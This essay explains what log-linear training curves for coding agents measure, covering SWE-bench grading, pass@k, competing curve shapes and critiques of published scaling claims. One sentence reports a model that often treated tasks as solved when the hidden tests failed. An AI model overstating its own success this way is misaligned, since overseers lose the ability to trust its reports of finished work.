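# Log-linear training curves for coding agents and what they predict

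## How coding agents are trained and scored

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by using tools to search a repository, edit files and run programs. Developers usually measure it on a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically graded programming tasks, and report the share of tasks it solves. That share tends to rise during training. A learning curve plots it at successive points in one training run.

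*daVinci-Dev*, a January 2026 paper on training coding agents, presents learning curves for two models. The share of tasks solved rose in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training steps, with an R-squared of about 0.90 (1 would be a perfect fit). The paper infers that performance had not yet leveled off and that further training would improve it.

Using the fitted curve to predict the results of further training means extrapolating beyond the training that has been run. Judging that extrapolation requires knowing what the two axes measure. The vertical axis shows the agent's score on several hundred old bug reports. The horizontal axis shows the number of updates made to the model's weights.

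### One task from start to finish

The bug reports come from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept the ones that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each change and dropped any task where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these for vague issues and unfair tests, and the 500 come from the tasks that passed.

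For each task, the agent gets the text of the issue and the repository from just before the fix. In the full benchmark, the average issue is 195 words long and the average repository has 438,000 lines of code. The human fix changed only about 33 of those lines, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes the complete record of one attempt at a task from SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-task subset of SWE-bench. The task concerns Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. A user had found that if a program passed the word GET to the library as raw bytes, the server answered "404 Not Found". The library was turning the bytes into the text `b'GET'`, including the letter b and the quotation marks, which servers don't recognise as a command.

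The model, GPT-4 Turbo, first searched for the file that the issue mentioned. It found two matches, ignored one as a leftover build copy, and opened the other. It saw the first 100 of 671 lines, searched the file for the suspicious function, and jumped to line 428. There it inserted three lines to decode bytes into ordinary text before the conversion. It then wrote and ran a short script that sends a request with GET as bytes, and got the status code for success. It deleted the script and submitted its change. The whole attempt took ten actions. The record of those actions and their results is called a trajectory. Solved tasks in that study took a median of 12 turns, though Anthropic engineers later saw a newer model take more than 100 turns on some tasks.

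The agent submits a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. The grader applies it and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check that the bug is gone. Tests in the second group passed both before and after, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch has to pass every test in both groups, and the agent never sees the tests. OpenAI published the hidden test for one SWE-bench Verified task, from the algebra library SymPy, alongside the issue. A user had reported that a function crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The test calls the function on that input and checks that it returns the right expression.

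The agent's Requests patch passed. The human fix used a helper function already in the library, whereas the agent wrote its own version of the same logic, which Yang and colleagues thought could be harder to maintain. This difference doesn't affect the score, because each task is marked only as solved or unsolved. The agent's own assessment doesn't affect it either. Anthropic engineers found that their model often treated a task as solved when the hidden tests failed.

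In that attempt, the scaffold supplied the commands for searching, viewing and editing. A scaffold is the program that gives a model its tools, feeds each result back to it and decides when to stop. With the SWE-agent scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of SWE-bench Lite, compared with 11% using a plain command line. OpenAI cited GPT-4 scores on the same subset ranging from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. A pass rate therefore measures a model and a scaffold together, so a learning curve isolates the effect of training only if the scaffold and its limits on time and length stay the same at every point.

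### Pass@1 and pass@k

The pass rate on most learning curves is pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves in a single attempt. (On SWE-bench the same number often goes by the name of resolve rate.) Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in *k* attempts. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can fix a bug on Monday and miss it on Tuesday. If *pᵢ* is the chance that the agent solves task *i* on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then over *N* tasks the expected values are:

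pass@1 = (1/*N*) Σ *pᵢ*

pass@k = (1/*N*) Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ]

Two agents with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks. An agent that always solves one and never the other has a pass@1 and a pass@2 of 50%. An agent that solves each task half the time has the same pass@1 but a pass@2 of 75%.

Real agents look more like the first. Verdent sells a coding agent, and its benchmark page, *Claude Sonnet 5*, lists the agent's scores on all 500 tasks as 76.1% at pass@1 and 81.2% at pass@3. If the agent had the same 76.1% chance of solving every task, three attempts would have solved nearly 99% of them. Most of the failures were therefore on tasks the agent failed repeatedly, so retrying helped little.

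Averaging scores over several runs of the benchmark gives a steadier estimate of pass@1. The *daVinci-Dev* team averaged four runs. It is less clear whether a score counts as pass@1 when the scaffold generates several candidate patches and picks one to submit, since it makes many attempts for a single submission. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, recommend watching the score from a single trajectory because it is closer to what a user of a coding tool gets.

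### What one training step does

A language model's behaviour depends on its billions of weights. A training step is one update of those weights, computed from one batch of examples. People who build agents also call each action within a task a step, but on the horizontal axis of a learning curve, a step always means an update of the weights.

A coding agent starts as a model pre-trained on a large, varied body of text. Three later stages can each produce a learning curve, and what happens in a step differs between them.

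Mid-training continues the work of pre-training on a large body of material from one domain. The training program cuts text into tokens, chunks of a few characters each. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the program records how much probability went to the token that actually follows. The loss *L* is the average of −log(probability) over all the tokens in the batch, so it falls as the model predicts better. The program then works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss (the gradient, ∇*L*) and moves all the weights a little way downhill. In its simplest form the update is

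new weights = old weights − *η* ∇*L*

where *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. For *daVinci-Dev* the material was mostly pull requests, which the team had rearranged into the order in which a developer might have worked: the issue, then the relevant files, then the edits. Each step used 1,024 such samples, and every token counted towards the loss, down to the contents of the files.

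Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same calculation to a smaller, more carefully selected set of trajectories, typically only successful ones from a stronger model. Trainers usually exclude tool output from the loss, so the model learns to produce the agent's side of the trajectory, such as searches and edits, but isn't trained to predict what the terminal will print.

Neither stage has task success anywhere in its loss. The program rewards good prediction of text, and a rising pass rate is a by-product.

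Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model directly for success, without trajectories to imitate. At each step, the current model attempts a batch of training tasks, usually several times each, and the training program runs the tests on every patch. In a common version, a passing attempt earns a reward of 1 and a failing one earns 0, and the program subtracts the task's average reward from each attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the successes score +0.75 and the failures −0.25. The update makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. If the model solves a task every time or never, the differences are all zero and the task contributes nothing to that update.

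An RL step takes a lot of computation because the model has to generate hundreds of trajectories before each update. Many developers use RL anyway. In *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, a survey whose later version runs to May 2026, Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025) counted 39 representative models for resolving software issues since February 2025, 24 of which used RL.

### From examples to steps

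For mid-training and fine-tuning, converting examples into steps takes one line of arithmetic. An epoch is one full pass through the training set, so

steps = examples × epochs ÷ batch size

In its fine-tuning stage, *daVinci-Dev* used about 18,500 successful trajectories and trained for five epochs with a batch size of 128. If each trajectory counts as one example, an epoch takes about 145 steps and the whole run about 723. The trajectories contain some 0.7 billion tokens in total, or roughly 38,000 each, so each step processes close to five million tokens. A batch size of 256 would have halved the number of steps for the same data.

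To plot a learning curve for such a run, the team saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at chosen moments in training. Saving one at the end of every epoch would give five. The team then runs each checkpoint in the scaffold on the benchmark and plots each score.

Each point on a training curve requires 500 trajectories for one pass over SWE-bench Verified, or 2,000 if four passes are averaged, so curves can be expected to have few points. Checkpoints from mid-training are harder to score, because a model that has just been trained on pull requests may be unable to operate a scaffold. *daVinci-Dev* could test its checkpoints directly only because its mid-training data included real agent trajectories. Without them, each checkpoint would have needed its own round of fine-tuning before it could attempt a task.

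### Why people read a learning curve forward

Teams mostly use a learning curve to predict what further training would achieve. At the end of a run, a team can train for longer, gather more data of the same kind, or put the money into a different method. The first two make sense only if the curve will keep climbing. For example, *daVinci-Dev* drew the Python part of its data from about 13 million pull requests and estimated that public repositories hold some 300 million. Collecting and processing the rest would be a large project, and the main evidence that it would be worthwhile is the slope of the curve so far.

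Other readers care more about what the next model will be able to do than about its cost. OpenAI prepared SWE-bench Verified as part of its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for handling severe risks from its own models that uses such tests to track and forecast how well a model can act without supervision. The framework calls for testing before, during and after training. A developer who can roughly predict the finished model's abilities from a half-finished training run has time to arrange safeguards before the model is complete. For people planning those safeguards, the dangerous error is a forecast that is too low, whereas investors lose money when a forecast is too high.

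## What a log-linear trend in pass rate means

When a team plots pass rate against the logarithm of training steps, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps sit at equal distances along the horizontal axis. A log-linear trend is a straight line on such a chart. Its formula is

*P* = *a* + *b* log₁₀(*S*)

where *P* is the pass rate in per cent and *S* is the number of training steps. The slope *b* is the number of percentage points the agent gains each time *S* grows tenfold. The intercept *a* is the height of the line at *S* = 1, where the logarithm is zero. It is easy to mistake *a* for the score of the model before training, but that model has had zero steps, and zero has no logarithm. Anyone fitting the line has to leave that point out.

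### The arithmetic of the line

A hypothetical agent solves 45% of its benchmark after 100 steps and 55% after 1,000. Steps grew tenfold and the pass rate rose by 10 points, so *b* = 10. Since log₁₀(100) = 2, the intercept is 45 − 20 = 25, and the line is *P* = 25 + 10 log₁₀(*S*). If the trend holds, the agent reaches 65% at 10,000 steps, which means the next 10 points take 9,000 more steps, compared with 900 for the previous 10.

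The gain from doubling the training is the same everywhere on the line:

*b* log₁₀(2*S*) − *b* log₁₀(*S*) = *b* log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.30*b*

For the invented agent that is 3 points, whether the team goes from 100 steps to 200 or from 5,000 to 10,000. The gain from one extra step is the derivative,

d*P*/d*S* = *b* / (*S* ln 10) ≈ 0.43*b*/*S*

which shrinks in proportion to 1/*S*. A hundred more steps add 3 points at step 100, about 0.4 points at step 1,000 and about 0.04 points at step 10,000. On a benchmark of 500 tasks a single task is worth 0.2 points, so by then a hundred steps buy a fifth of a task.

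Solving the formula for *S* gives the cost of a target score:

*S* = 10^((*P* − *a*)/*b*)

Training steps grow exponentially with the pass rate. With *b* = 10, each added point multiplies the total number of steps by about 1.26. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) criticizes the charts OpenAI published with its o1 model because a straight line looks like healthy progress while the logarithmic axis hides how quickly the required compute grows. The essay also notes that these charts are properly called "linear-log", and that "log-linear" refers to charts with the logarithm on the vertical axis. Papers on training language models mostly still use "log-linear" for a straight line against log steps.

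The invented line reaches 100% when log₁₀(*S*) = 7.5, at about 32 million steps, and gives 105% at 100 million. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the real curve has to bend away from the line by about 32 million steps. If some tasks are impossible to pass, the bend comes sooner. With a maximum of 80%, for example, the line reaches that maximum at about 316,000 steps.

So the formula can only describe part of training. But 32 million steps is 32,000 times as much training as the invented agent has had, so the 100% limit proves that the line eventually fails but gives almost no information about the next doubling. A forecaster needs to know which larger curve the line is part of to predict the result of that doubling.

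### Curves that can pass for it

The best-known scaling trends are power laws in loss:

*L* = *L*∞ + *k* *S*^(−*α*)

Here *L* is the model's average error in predicting text, *L*∞ is the level it can't get below, and *k* and *α* are positive constants. Each doubling of training shrinks the remaining gap, *L* − *L*∞, by the same fraction, so the gains get smaller with each doubling. On a log-linear trend they stay constant. A second formula is also needed to convert loss into the number of solved tasks. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) models accuracy directly as exp(−*A*/*C*^*α*), where *C* is computing power and *A* is a constant. This curve is S-shaped when plotted against log *C*. It is steepest at an accuracy of about 37% and levels off at 100%.

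A different candidate is a power law in the pass rate itself:

*P* = *c* *S*^*β*

Taking logarithms of both sides of *P* = *cSᵝ* gives log *P* = log *c* + *β* log *S*, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Each doubling of *S* multiplies the pass rate by a constant instead of adding a constant to it. If only the horizontal axis is logarithmic, the curve bends upward.

A log-linear trend is easy to confuse with a power law. *SWE-Dev* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of coding agents trained on different numbers of trajectories as rising steadily with the logarithm of data size, "following a near-linear trend in log-log space". Both forms rise with the logarithm of data size, but only a power law is linear in log-log space. The paper's 7B model (seven billion weights) solved 13.0% of SWE-bench Verified after training on 574 trajectories and 22.8% after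 16,639. A log-linear trend through those two points gains 6.7 percentage points per tenfold increase in data. A power law through them has *β* ≈ 0.17, so each doubling of the data multiplies the pass rate by about 1.12.

At about 3,100 trajectories, halfway between the two points on the logarithmic axis, the log-linear trend gives a pass rate of 17.9% and the power law gives 17.2%, a difference of three or four tasks out of 500. With 100 times as much data as the largest set, the log-linear trend gives 36% and the power law gives 49%.

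The log-sigmoid curve is S-shaped against the logarithm of training:

*P* = *P*₀ + (*A* − *P*₀) / (1 + (*S*mid/*S*)^*B*)

*P*₀ is the starting pass rate and *A* is the ceiling. *S*mid is the number of steps at which the agent has made half of the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted this curve to RL runs, mostly on mathematics problems, with GPU-hours in place of steps. They also show that far beyond the midpoint the curve approaches *A* − *D*/*S*^*B*, where *D* is a constant, so the gap to the ceiling shrinks as a power law.

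Near its midpoint a log-sigmoid is almost straight, for a reason that shows up in its series expansion. Write *x* = *B* ln(*S*/*S*mid). The share of the total gain achieved so far is then

1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) = 1/2 + *x*/4 − *x*³/48 + …

The curve is nearly straight around its midpoint because it has no *x*² term there, where it changes from bending upward to bending downward. Its slope at the midpoint is about 0.58*B*(*A* − *P*₀) points per tenfold increase.

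Other kinds of curve can therefore look log-linear over a limited range of steps. The table compares the invented agent's line with three curves chosen to agree with it between 100 and 1,000 steps: a power law in pass rate, a log-sigmoid that rises from 30% to a ceiling of 70%, and a log-sigmoid that rises from 0% to a ceiling of 100%.

| Steps | Log-linear | Power law in pass rate | Log-sigmoid, ceiling 70% | Log-sigmoid, ceiling 100% |
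|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.1 | 45.0 |
| 316 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1,000 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 54.9 | 55.0 |
| 10,000 | 65.0 | 67.2 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| 100,000 | 75.0 | 82.2 | 67.0 | 73.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 85.0 | 100.4 | 68.8 | 80.2 |

Up to 1,000 steps, the four curves stay within about a quarter of a percentage point of each other, roughly one task in 500, so no benchmark run could distinguish them. At 10,000 steps they span 4.5 points, and at a million the power law has passed 100% while one of the log-sigmoids has almost stopped rising. A straight stretch of the curve is therefore compatible with a ceiling of either 70% or 100%.

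How long a log-sigmoid stays roughly straight depends on *B*. Going from 20% to 80% of the total gain requires multiplying the amount of training by 16^(1/*B*). For the invented curve with the 70% ceiling, *B* is 0.43 and the factor is nearly 600. Khatri and colleagues fitted *B* = 1.92 for their main recipe, so the factor is only about 4. A team watching the middle of that run would have seen a fairly straight line that would soon flatten.

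A straight stretch can appear without any learning. Forethought discusses experiments on SWE-bench and other benchmarks in which a model with fixed weights attempts each problem up to thousands of times. Between about 20% and about 80%, the share of problems solved at least once (pass@k) typically looks close to linear against the logarithm of the number of attempts.

### Tasks that fall one after another

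One explanation for why pass rate would follow the logarithm of training assumes that each task has a threshold, an amount of training after which the agent begins to solve it. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed this idea for loss in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a model's knowledge comes in discrete skills, that it learns the most frequently used skills first, and that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often the training data requires it. If the frequencies follow a power law, so does the loss.

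One test of the mechanism used a toy problem with 500 subtasks. In each, a small network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, at a different time for each, but the average loss over all 500 fell as a smooth power law.

Their argument concerns loss, but it extends to pass rates with little trouble. (The extension is not in their paper.) Suppose task *i* has threshold *Tᵢ*, and the agent fails it before *Tᵢ* steps and solves it afterwards. The pass rate after *S* steps is then the share of tasks with thresholds at or below *S*:

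*P*(*S*) = 100 × (number of tasks with *Tᵢ* ≤ *S*) / (number of tasks)

This is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds. Its slope against log₁₀(*S*) is their density, the share of tasks whose thresholds lie in the tenfold range of *S* that training is now passing through. A straight line means the density is constant. If the invented agent's benchmark has 500 tasks, its slope of 10 points means 50 tasks have thresholds between 100 and 1,000 steps.

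For the line to continue, the agent must learn to solve another 50 tasks between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, 50 more between 10,000 and 100,000, and so on. At 1,000 steps it still fails 225 tasks, enough for four and a half more tenfold increases, which gives the figure of 32 million steps. That figure assumes the 225 tasks are spread out in this way. If 150 of them are out of reach for this kind of training, the pass rate can't rise above 70%, however evenly the agent learned the first 275.

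The measured curve counts only tasks whose thresholds the agent has already passed, so it gives no direct information about the rest. Forecasting that the line will continue assumes that the unsolved tasks are spread as evenly as the solved ones, and that assumption needs a separate argument. A smooth distribution of thresholds makes an abrupt stop less likely. For instance, if the logarithms of the thresholds follow a bell curve, the density within half a standard deviation of the peak stays above 88% of its maximum, so the pass-rate curve looks straight there and then flattens gradually.

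Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, study a case where the even spread has a known cause, using a very simple language model that predicts the next word from the current one alone. In ordinary text, the *k*-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/*k* (Zipf's law). Under gradient descent, the error on that word shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/*k*) per step, so it barely changes at first and is nearly gone after a small multiple of *k* steps. Each word's contribution to the total loss is also proportional to 1/*k*, so words 10 to 100 together contribute about as much as words 100 to 1,000. Every tenfold increase in steps therefore removes about the same amount of loss.

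For a large vocabulary of *d* words, the share of the removable loss that remains after *t* steps comes to

1 − log(2*t*)/log(*d*)

This is a straight line in log *t*, and it ends at *t* = *d*/2, when the model has no words left to learn. On real text with a vocabulary of 32,000, the measured curve came close to the prediction. But if word frequencies fall off as 1/*k*^*α* with *α* above 1, the curve is a power law instead of a straight line. This is also a toy model, and it predicts loss rather than pass rate. It is useful here because it contains the full threshold explanation in a form one can check, including where the line ends.

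Nobody has shown that software bugs follow Zipf's law. The shape of the trend depends on the benchmark as well as the training. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, the number of skills learned grows as a power of the number of training steps, so a benchmark with exactly one task per skill would produce a power law in pass rate, which is straight on log-log axes. A benchmark that tested the *n*-th skill with frequency proportional to 1/*n* would produce a log-linear trend from the same training run. The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified weren't selecting for an even spread of thresholds.

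Sharp thresholds are an idealisation too. Michaud and colleagues found that as real language models got larger, some predictions improved abruptly at one size, but most improved at several sizes. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the original model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. If an agent's chance of solving a task climbs gradually, the pass rate is a blurred version of the threshold distribution. The blurring smooths out gaps between task thresholds, so the curve looks straighter than the distribution.

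Repeated sampling is a similar case with better-established mathematics. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. The average of this chance over a benchmark often falls more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that −log(pass@k) follows a power law in *k* if and only if the distribution of *p* across tasks follows a power law near zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) restates this as two regimes: the share of tasks still unsolved falls as a power of *k* when there are enough very hard tasks, and faster than any power when such tasks are scarce enough.

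The theorem is about attempts rather than training steps, so it doesn't apply to training curves. But it has the same structure as the threshold account. In both, the later part of the curve depends on the tasks the model almost never solves, which the earlier part measures least accurately.

### A derivation from reinforcement learning

The threshold account takes as given the order in which the agent learns to solve tasks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the RL updates and proves that both the log-linear and the log-sigmoid curve approximate the resulting progress over a limited range.

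The theorems assume a heavily simplified model that answers a question by choosing a strategy from a fixed list and then carrying it out. The model trains on a single prompt. After a certain point, it stops getting better at carrying out valid strategies, and only its choice of strategy changes. From then on, it is equally likely to choose any of the valid strategies, and equally likely to choose any of the invalid ones. Every benchmark task is similar enough to the training prompt to benefit from what the model learns there, but training changes only how the model chooses strategies for those tasks, not how well it carries them out. The usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model is vanishingly small.

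Let *u* be the probability that the model picks a valid strategy on the training prompt, and let *C* be the training time since execution stopped improving. Under these assumptions

d*u*/d*C* ∝ [*u*(1 − *u*)]²

Progress is slow when *u* is near 0 or 1, because RL learns little from attempts that nearly all fail or nearly all succeed. As a result, *u* rises along an S-shaped curve.

The theorems show that some log-linear curve and some log-sigmoid curve each stay close to the benchmark score throughout a stretch of training in which *u* goes from *u*₁ to *u*₂. When the stretch is short, the largest error is at most proportional to (*u*₂ − *u*₁)², so halving the range cuts the error bound to about a quarter.

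The range is a range of probability, and it corresponds to surprisingly little training. Solving the equation above for time gives the training needed to reach a given *u*. If *u* starts at 10%, the value Cheng and colleagues use for illustration, reaching 60% takes only about 1.5 times as much training as reaching 30%, and reaching 95% takes 2.4 times as much as reaching 65%. The invented agent's forecast of 65% relied on a tenfold increase in training.

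The error bounds are also looser than they first appear. The paper's main text puts them below 1% for ranges of up to 30 percentage points, but its appendix, for *u* going from 65% to 95% in one setting, gives bounds of 1.75 points for the log-linear curve and 4.90 for the log-sigmoid. In that setting, the formulas imply that the score on the benchmark task rises by only about five points, from 94.4% to 99.4%. A horizontal line through the middle of that range would be off by at most about 2.5 points, which is less than the log-sigmoid's bound. These are worst-case bounds, though, and an actual fit may do much better.

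Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough interval, on an ordinary axis as well as a logarithmic one, with an error that shrinks as the square of the interval's length. The squared error in the theorems is therefore no special reason to expect pass rate to follow the logarithm of training rather than some other smooth function of it. The theorems do show that, in this model, a log-linear trend can fit an S-shaped process with a ceiling well while the process is still climbing. When Cheng and colleagues extended two real runs to nearly twice the compute they had fitted, one followed the straight line more closely and the other flattened.

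The equation implies that when a model trains on one task by itself, *u* rises almost suddenly if training is plotted on a logarithmic axis. If *u* starts at 1%, going from 30% to 90% takes only 16% as much training as reaching 30% did. If *u* starts at 0.1%, the rise comes about nine times later. A collection of such tasks, trained separately, would produce a log-linear trend if their starting probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many tasks between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%.

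That extension goes beyond the theorems, in which the model improves on a benchmark task only because the task resembles one training prompt. But it suggests that, before training, a team could sample the starting model many times on each task to see whether pass rates on the tasks it rarely solves are spread out evenly or are mostly zero.

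## Published training curves for coding agents

Most published training curves for coding agents come from groups that release their models and describe how they trained them. The best-documented ones start from Qwen models, a family of openly released language models from Alibaba, and measure progress on SWE-bench Verified, so their vertical axes are much the same. The benchmark's tasks are agentic and held out, meaning that the agent isn't supposed to have trained on them. The *daVinci-Dev* team removed every pull request from the benchmark's repositories from its training data. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Skywork-SWE* and warn that training on other pull requests from those repositories can inflate the score.

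The horizontal axes vary more. Some teams count training steps, others count trajectories, and one counts "samples", which could mean new trajectories or repeated passes over old ones.

### The daVinci-Dev runs

Each learning curve in *daVinci-Dev* follows a single mid-training run, one for Qwen2.5-32B and one for Qwen2.5-72B. The training mixture contained 46.4 billion tokens, about 41.9 billion from six million Python pull requests and the other 4.5 billion from trajectories that GLM-4.6, a stronger open model, had produced in the SWE-agent scaffold. Each model trained on this mixture once, which comes to about 6,000 steps if each pull request and each trajectory counts as one sample.

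The team tested checkpoints in SWE-agent, with up to 100 actions per task. At the end of mid-training, the 32B model scored 49.9% and the 72B model scored 54.9%. R-squared was about 0.90 for both. The paper's headline results of 56.1% and 58.5% are not on the plotted curves because those models trained on a larger mixture and were then fine-tuned.

The trajectories seem to account for much of the curves' height. Mid-training on trajectories alone brought the models to 43.7% and 47.1%. Adding the pull requests made the mixture ten times larger and raised the scores by 6.2 and 7.7 points. Because the pull requests are a different kind of data, this increase isn't equivalent to a tenfold move along the plotted curve.

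Another experiment in the paper comes close to testing the team's forecast that more training would bring further gains. The team first trained the models on 26.7 billion tokens of pull requests in many programming languages, then on the same mixture as before, which increased the total number of training tokens by more than half. After fine-tuning, the 32B model scored 2.5 points higher with the extra data (56.1% against 53.6%). The 72B model scored only 0.7 points higher (58.5% against 57.8%), a difference of three or four tasks out of 500.

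That is weak support for the forecast, at least for the larger model. The result is also hard to interpret, because the extra data was less like the benchmark, which is all Python, and the fine-tuning that followed may have hidden part of the difference. Testing the forecast properly would take more Python pull requests of the same quality. The team had already drawn on about 740,000 Python repositories, and it proposes getting more data by adding other languages and relaxing its filters. Either change would alter the kind of data as well as the amount.

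### Four fine-tuning curves from OpenSWE

A second project under the daVinci name produced curves for supervised fine-tuning. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built OpenSWE, a set of 45,320 coding tasks from about 12,800 Python repositories. Each task has its own environment, a sealed copy of the repository with the right software installed and the tests ready to run. GLM-4.7, the successor to GLM-4.6, attempted every task four times. The team kept successful trajectories only from tasks that the model solved once or twice, which removed trivial and impossible tasks. This left about 13,000 trajectories from roughly 9,000 tasks.

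The team then fine-tuned the 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5 for five epochs. It tested each in two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, with up to 300 actions per task. That gives four curves:

| Model and scaffold | Correlation *r* | R-squared (*r*²) | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, OpenHands | 0.882 | 0.78 | 59.8% |
| 32B, SWE-agent | 0.893 | 0.80 | 62.4% |
| 72B, SWE-agent | 0.911 | 0.83 | 66.0% |
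| 72B, OpenHands | 0.972 | 0.94 | 65.0% |

Fu and colleagues report the correlation *r* between pass rate and the logarithm of training steps. For a straight-line fit, squaring *r* gives R-squared, which can be compared with the R-squared of 0.90 in *daVinci-Dev*. Three of the four fits have a lower R-squared than that, although their unsquared values are similar to 0.90 or higher.

The team reports that none of the four curves shows signs of saturation and that a larger training set would bring further gains. But the curves cover a narrow range of training steps. For the OpenHands scaffold, the team compares the models at steps 199 and 544, which is less than a tripling. If the log-linear trend held, repeating that gain would require about 1,500 steps in total. With five epochs and a batch size of 128, as before, that means about 38,000 trajectories, or 24,000 more than the team had. The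 whole project cost about $1.47 million, roughly $110 for each trajectory that survived the filters. At that rate, the additional trajectories would cost around $2.7 million.

It is also unclear whether the curve shows the effect of more data or of longer training. The team describes building training subsets of different sizes, which would make it a data-scaling curve, but the horizontal axis shows training steps, and the team also says that it evaluated checkpoints. The final step count, 544, fits a single complete run. At 128 trajectories per step over five epochs, that run would use about 13,900 distinct trajectories, close to the full set. If the earlier points are checkpoints from the same run, they show the effect of training repeatedly on the same trajectories, which doesn't directly support the forecast about a larger training set.

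The team also claims that larger models benefit more from scaling. In SWE-agent, the 72B model's lead grew from about 3.1 points early in training to 3.6 at about step 484, a difference of two or three tasks. In OpenHands, the lead was 5.2 points at both step 199 and step 544.

The paper tests the effect of more data by combining OpenSWE with trajectories from SWE-rebench, an earlier public set of tasks also drawn from GitHub. The 72B model gained 2.0 points in SWE-agent, reaching 68.0%, and 0.5 points in OpenHands. The 32B model gained 0.5 points in OpenHands but lost 1.0 in SWE-agent. Fu and colleagues suggest that smaller models cope less well with mixed sources. They may be right, but then the forecast applies only to more data from the same source, and the curve did not predict the 32B model's loss.

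The source of the trajectories may matter too, since the models were learning to imitate GLM-4.7. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured GLM-4.7 at 66.2% on the same benchmark in an openly available scaffold, and lists 73.8% for GLM-4.7's developers' own setup. By the first figure, the 72B student had already caught up with its teacher, which is a reason to doubt that the next 24,000 trajectories from the same teacher would help as much as the first 14,000. The student may not have been near its limit, though, because fine-tuning used only successful trajectories and could in principle produce an agent more reliable than the one it copied.

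### Curves that count trajectories

The claim that coding agents show no saturation predates both daVinci projects. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) made it in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, about a training set of only 491 trajectories. They built 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories, with about 200 hours of human work to set up the environments, and had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt them. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in programming, on the successful attempts. The 32B model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6% in the OpenHands scaffold.

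The team saw "no signs of saturation at 491 trajectories" and thought it was limited by its budget for generating trajectories, since it still had tasks left. Within months, other groups trained the same model on many more trajectories and got much higher scores, as the lack of saturation had suggested.

One of these groups, Zeng and colleagues, automated task construction and produced 10,169 tasks from 2,531 repositories. They collected 8,209 successful trajectories from various commercial and open models and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on them for three epochs. In OpenHands, with at most 100 turns, the pass rate rose from 6.4% to 38.0%. They describe the pass rate as clearly log-linear in the number of trajectories, and again found no signs of saturation with the largest training set.

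Extending this curve would have been hard because successful trajectories were difficult to collect. On a log-linear trend, another gain of the same size would require another 8,209 of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful of the models that produced the trajectories, solved only 20% of the tasks, and most of the others solved far fewer. The team would have had to build thousands of new tasks, find a stronger model to attempt them, or collect several solutions to the same tasks. Training compute wasn't the obstacle, since fine-tuning took 12 hours on eight GPUs.

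Wang and colleagues, whose 7B model rose from 13.0% to 22.8%, also trained a 32B model. It reached 34.0%, and they report that it improved more sharply with data than the 7B model did. They conclude, more cautiously than most, that they saw no saturation "within the explored range". However, they used a batch size of 32 for training sets of up to 10,000 trajectories and 64 for larger ones, so the largest runs differ from the others in batch size as well as the amount of data.

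These trajectories also differ from those in the other two studies. They came from DeepSeek-V3, an open model, and nobody had checked whether most of the final patches worked. The team later had a language model compare each patch with the human fix and discarded about 35% of the trajectories. Agents trained on the remaining 65% scored almost the same as those trained on the full set. On a chart of score against number of trajectories, this filtering moves the point left with almost no change in height, so the original count overstates how much useful data the set contained.

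Checking patches against tests had a bigger effect. In a separate experiment on 7B models, Wang and colleagues reached 21.2% with about 2,300 trajectories that had passed their tests. The unchecked set needed 16,639 trajectories to reach 22.8%. (The two experiments may not have started from the same model, so the comparison is rough.)

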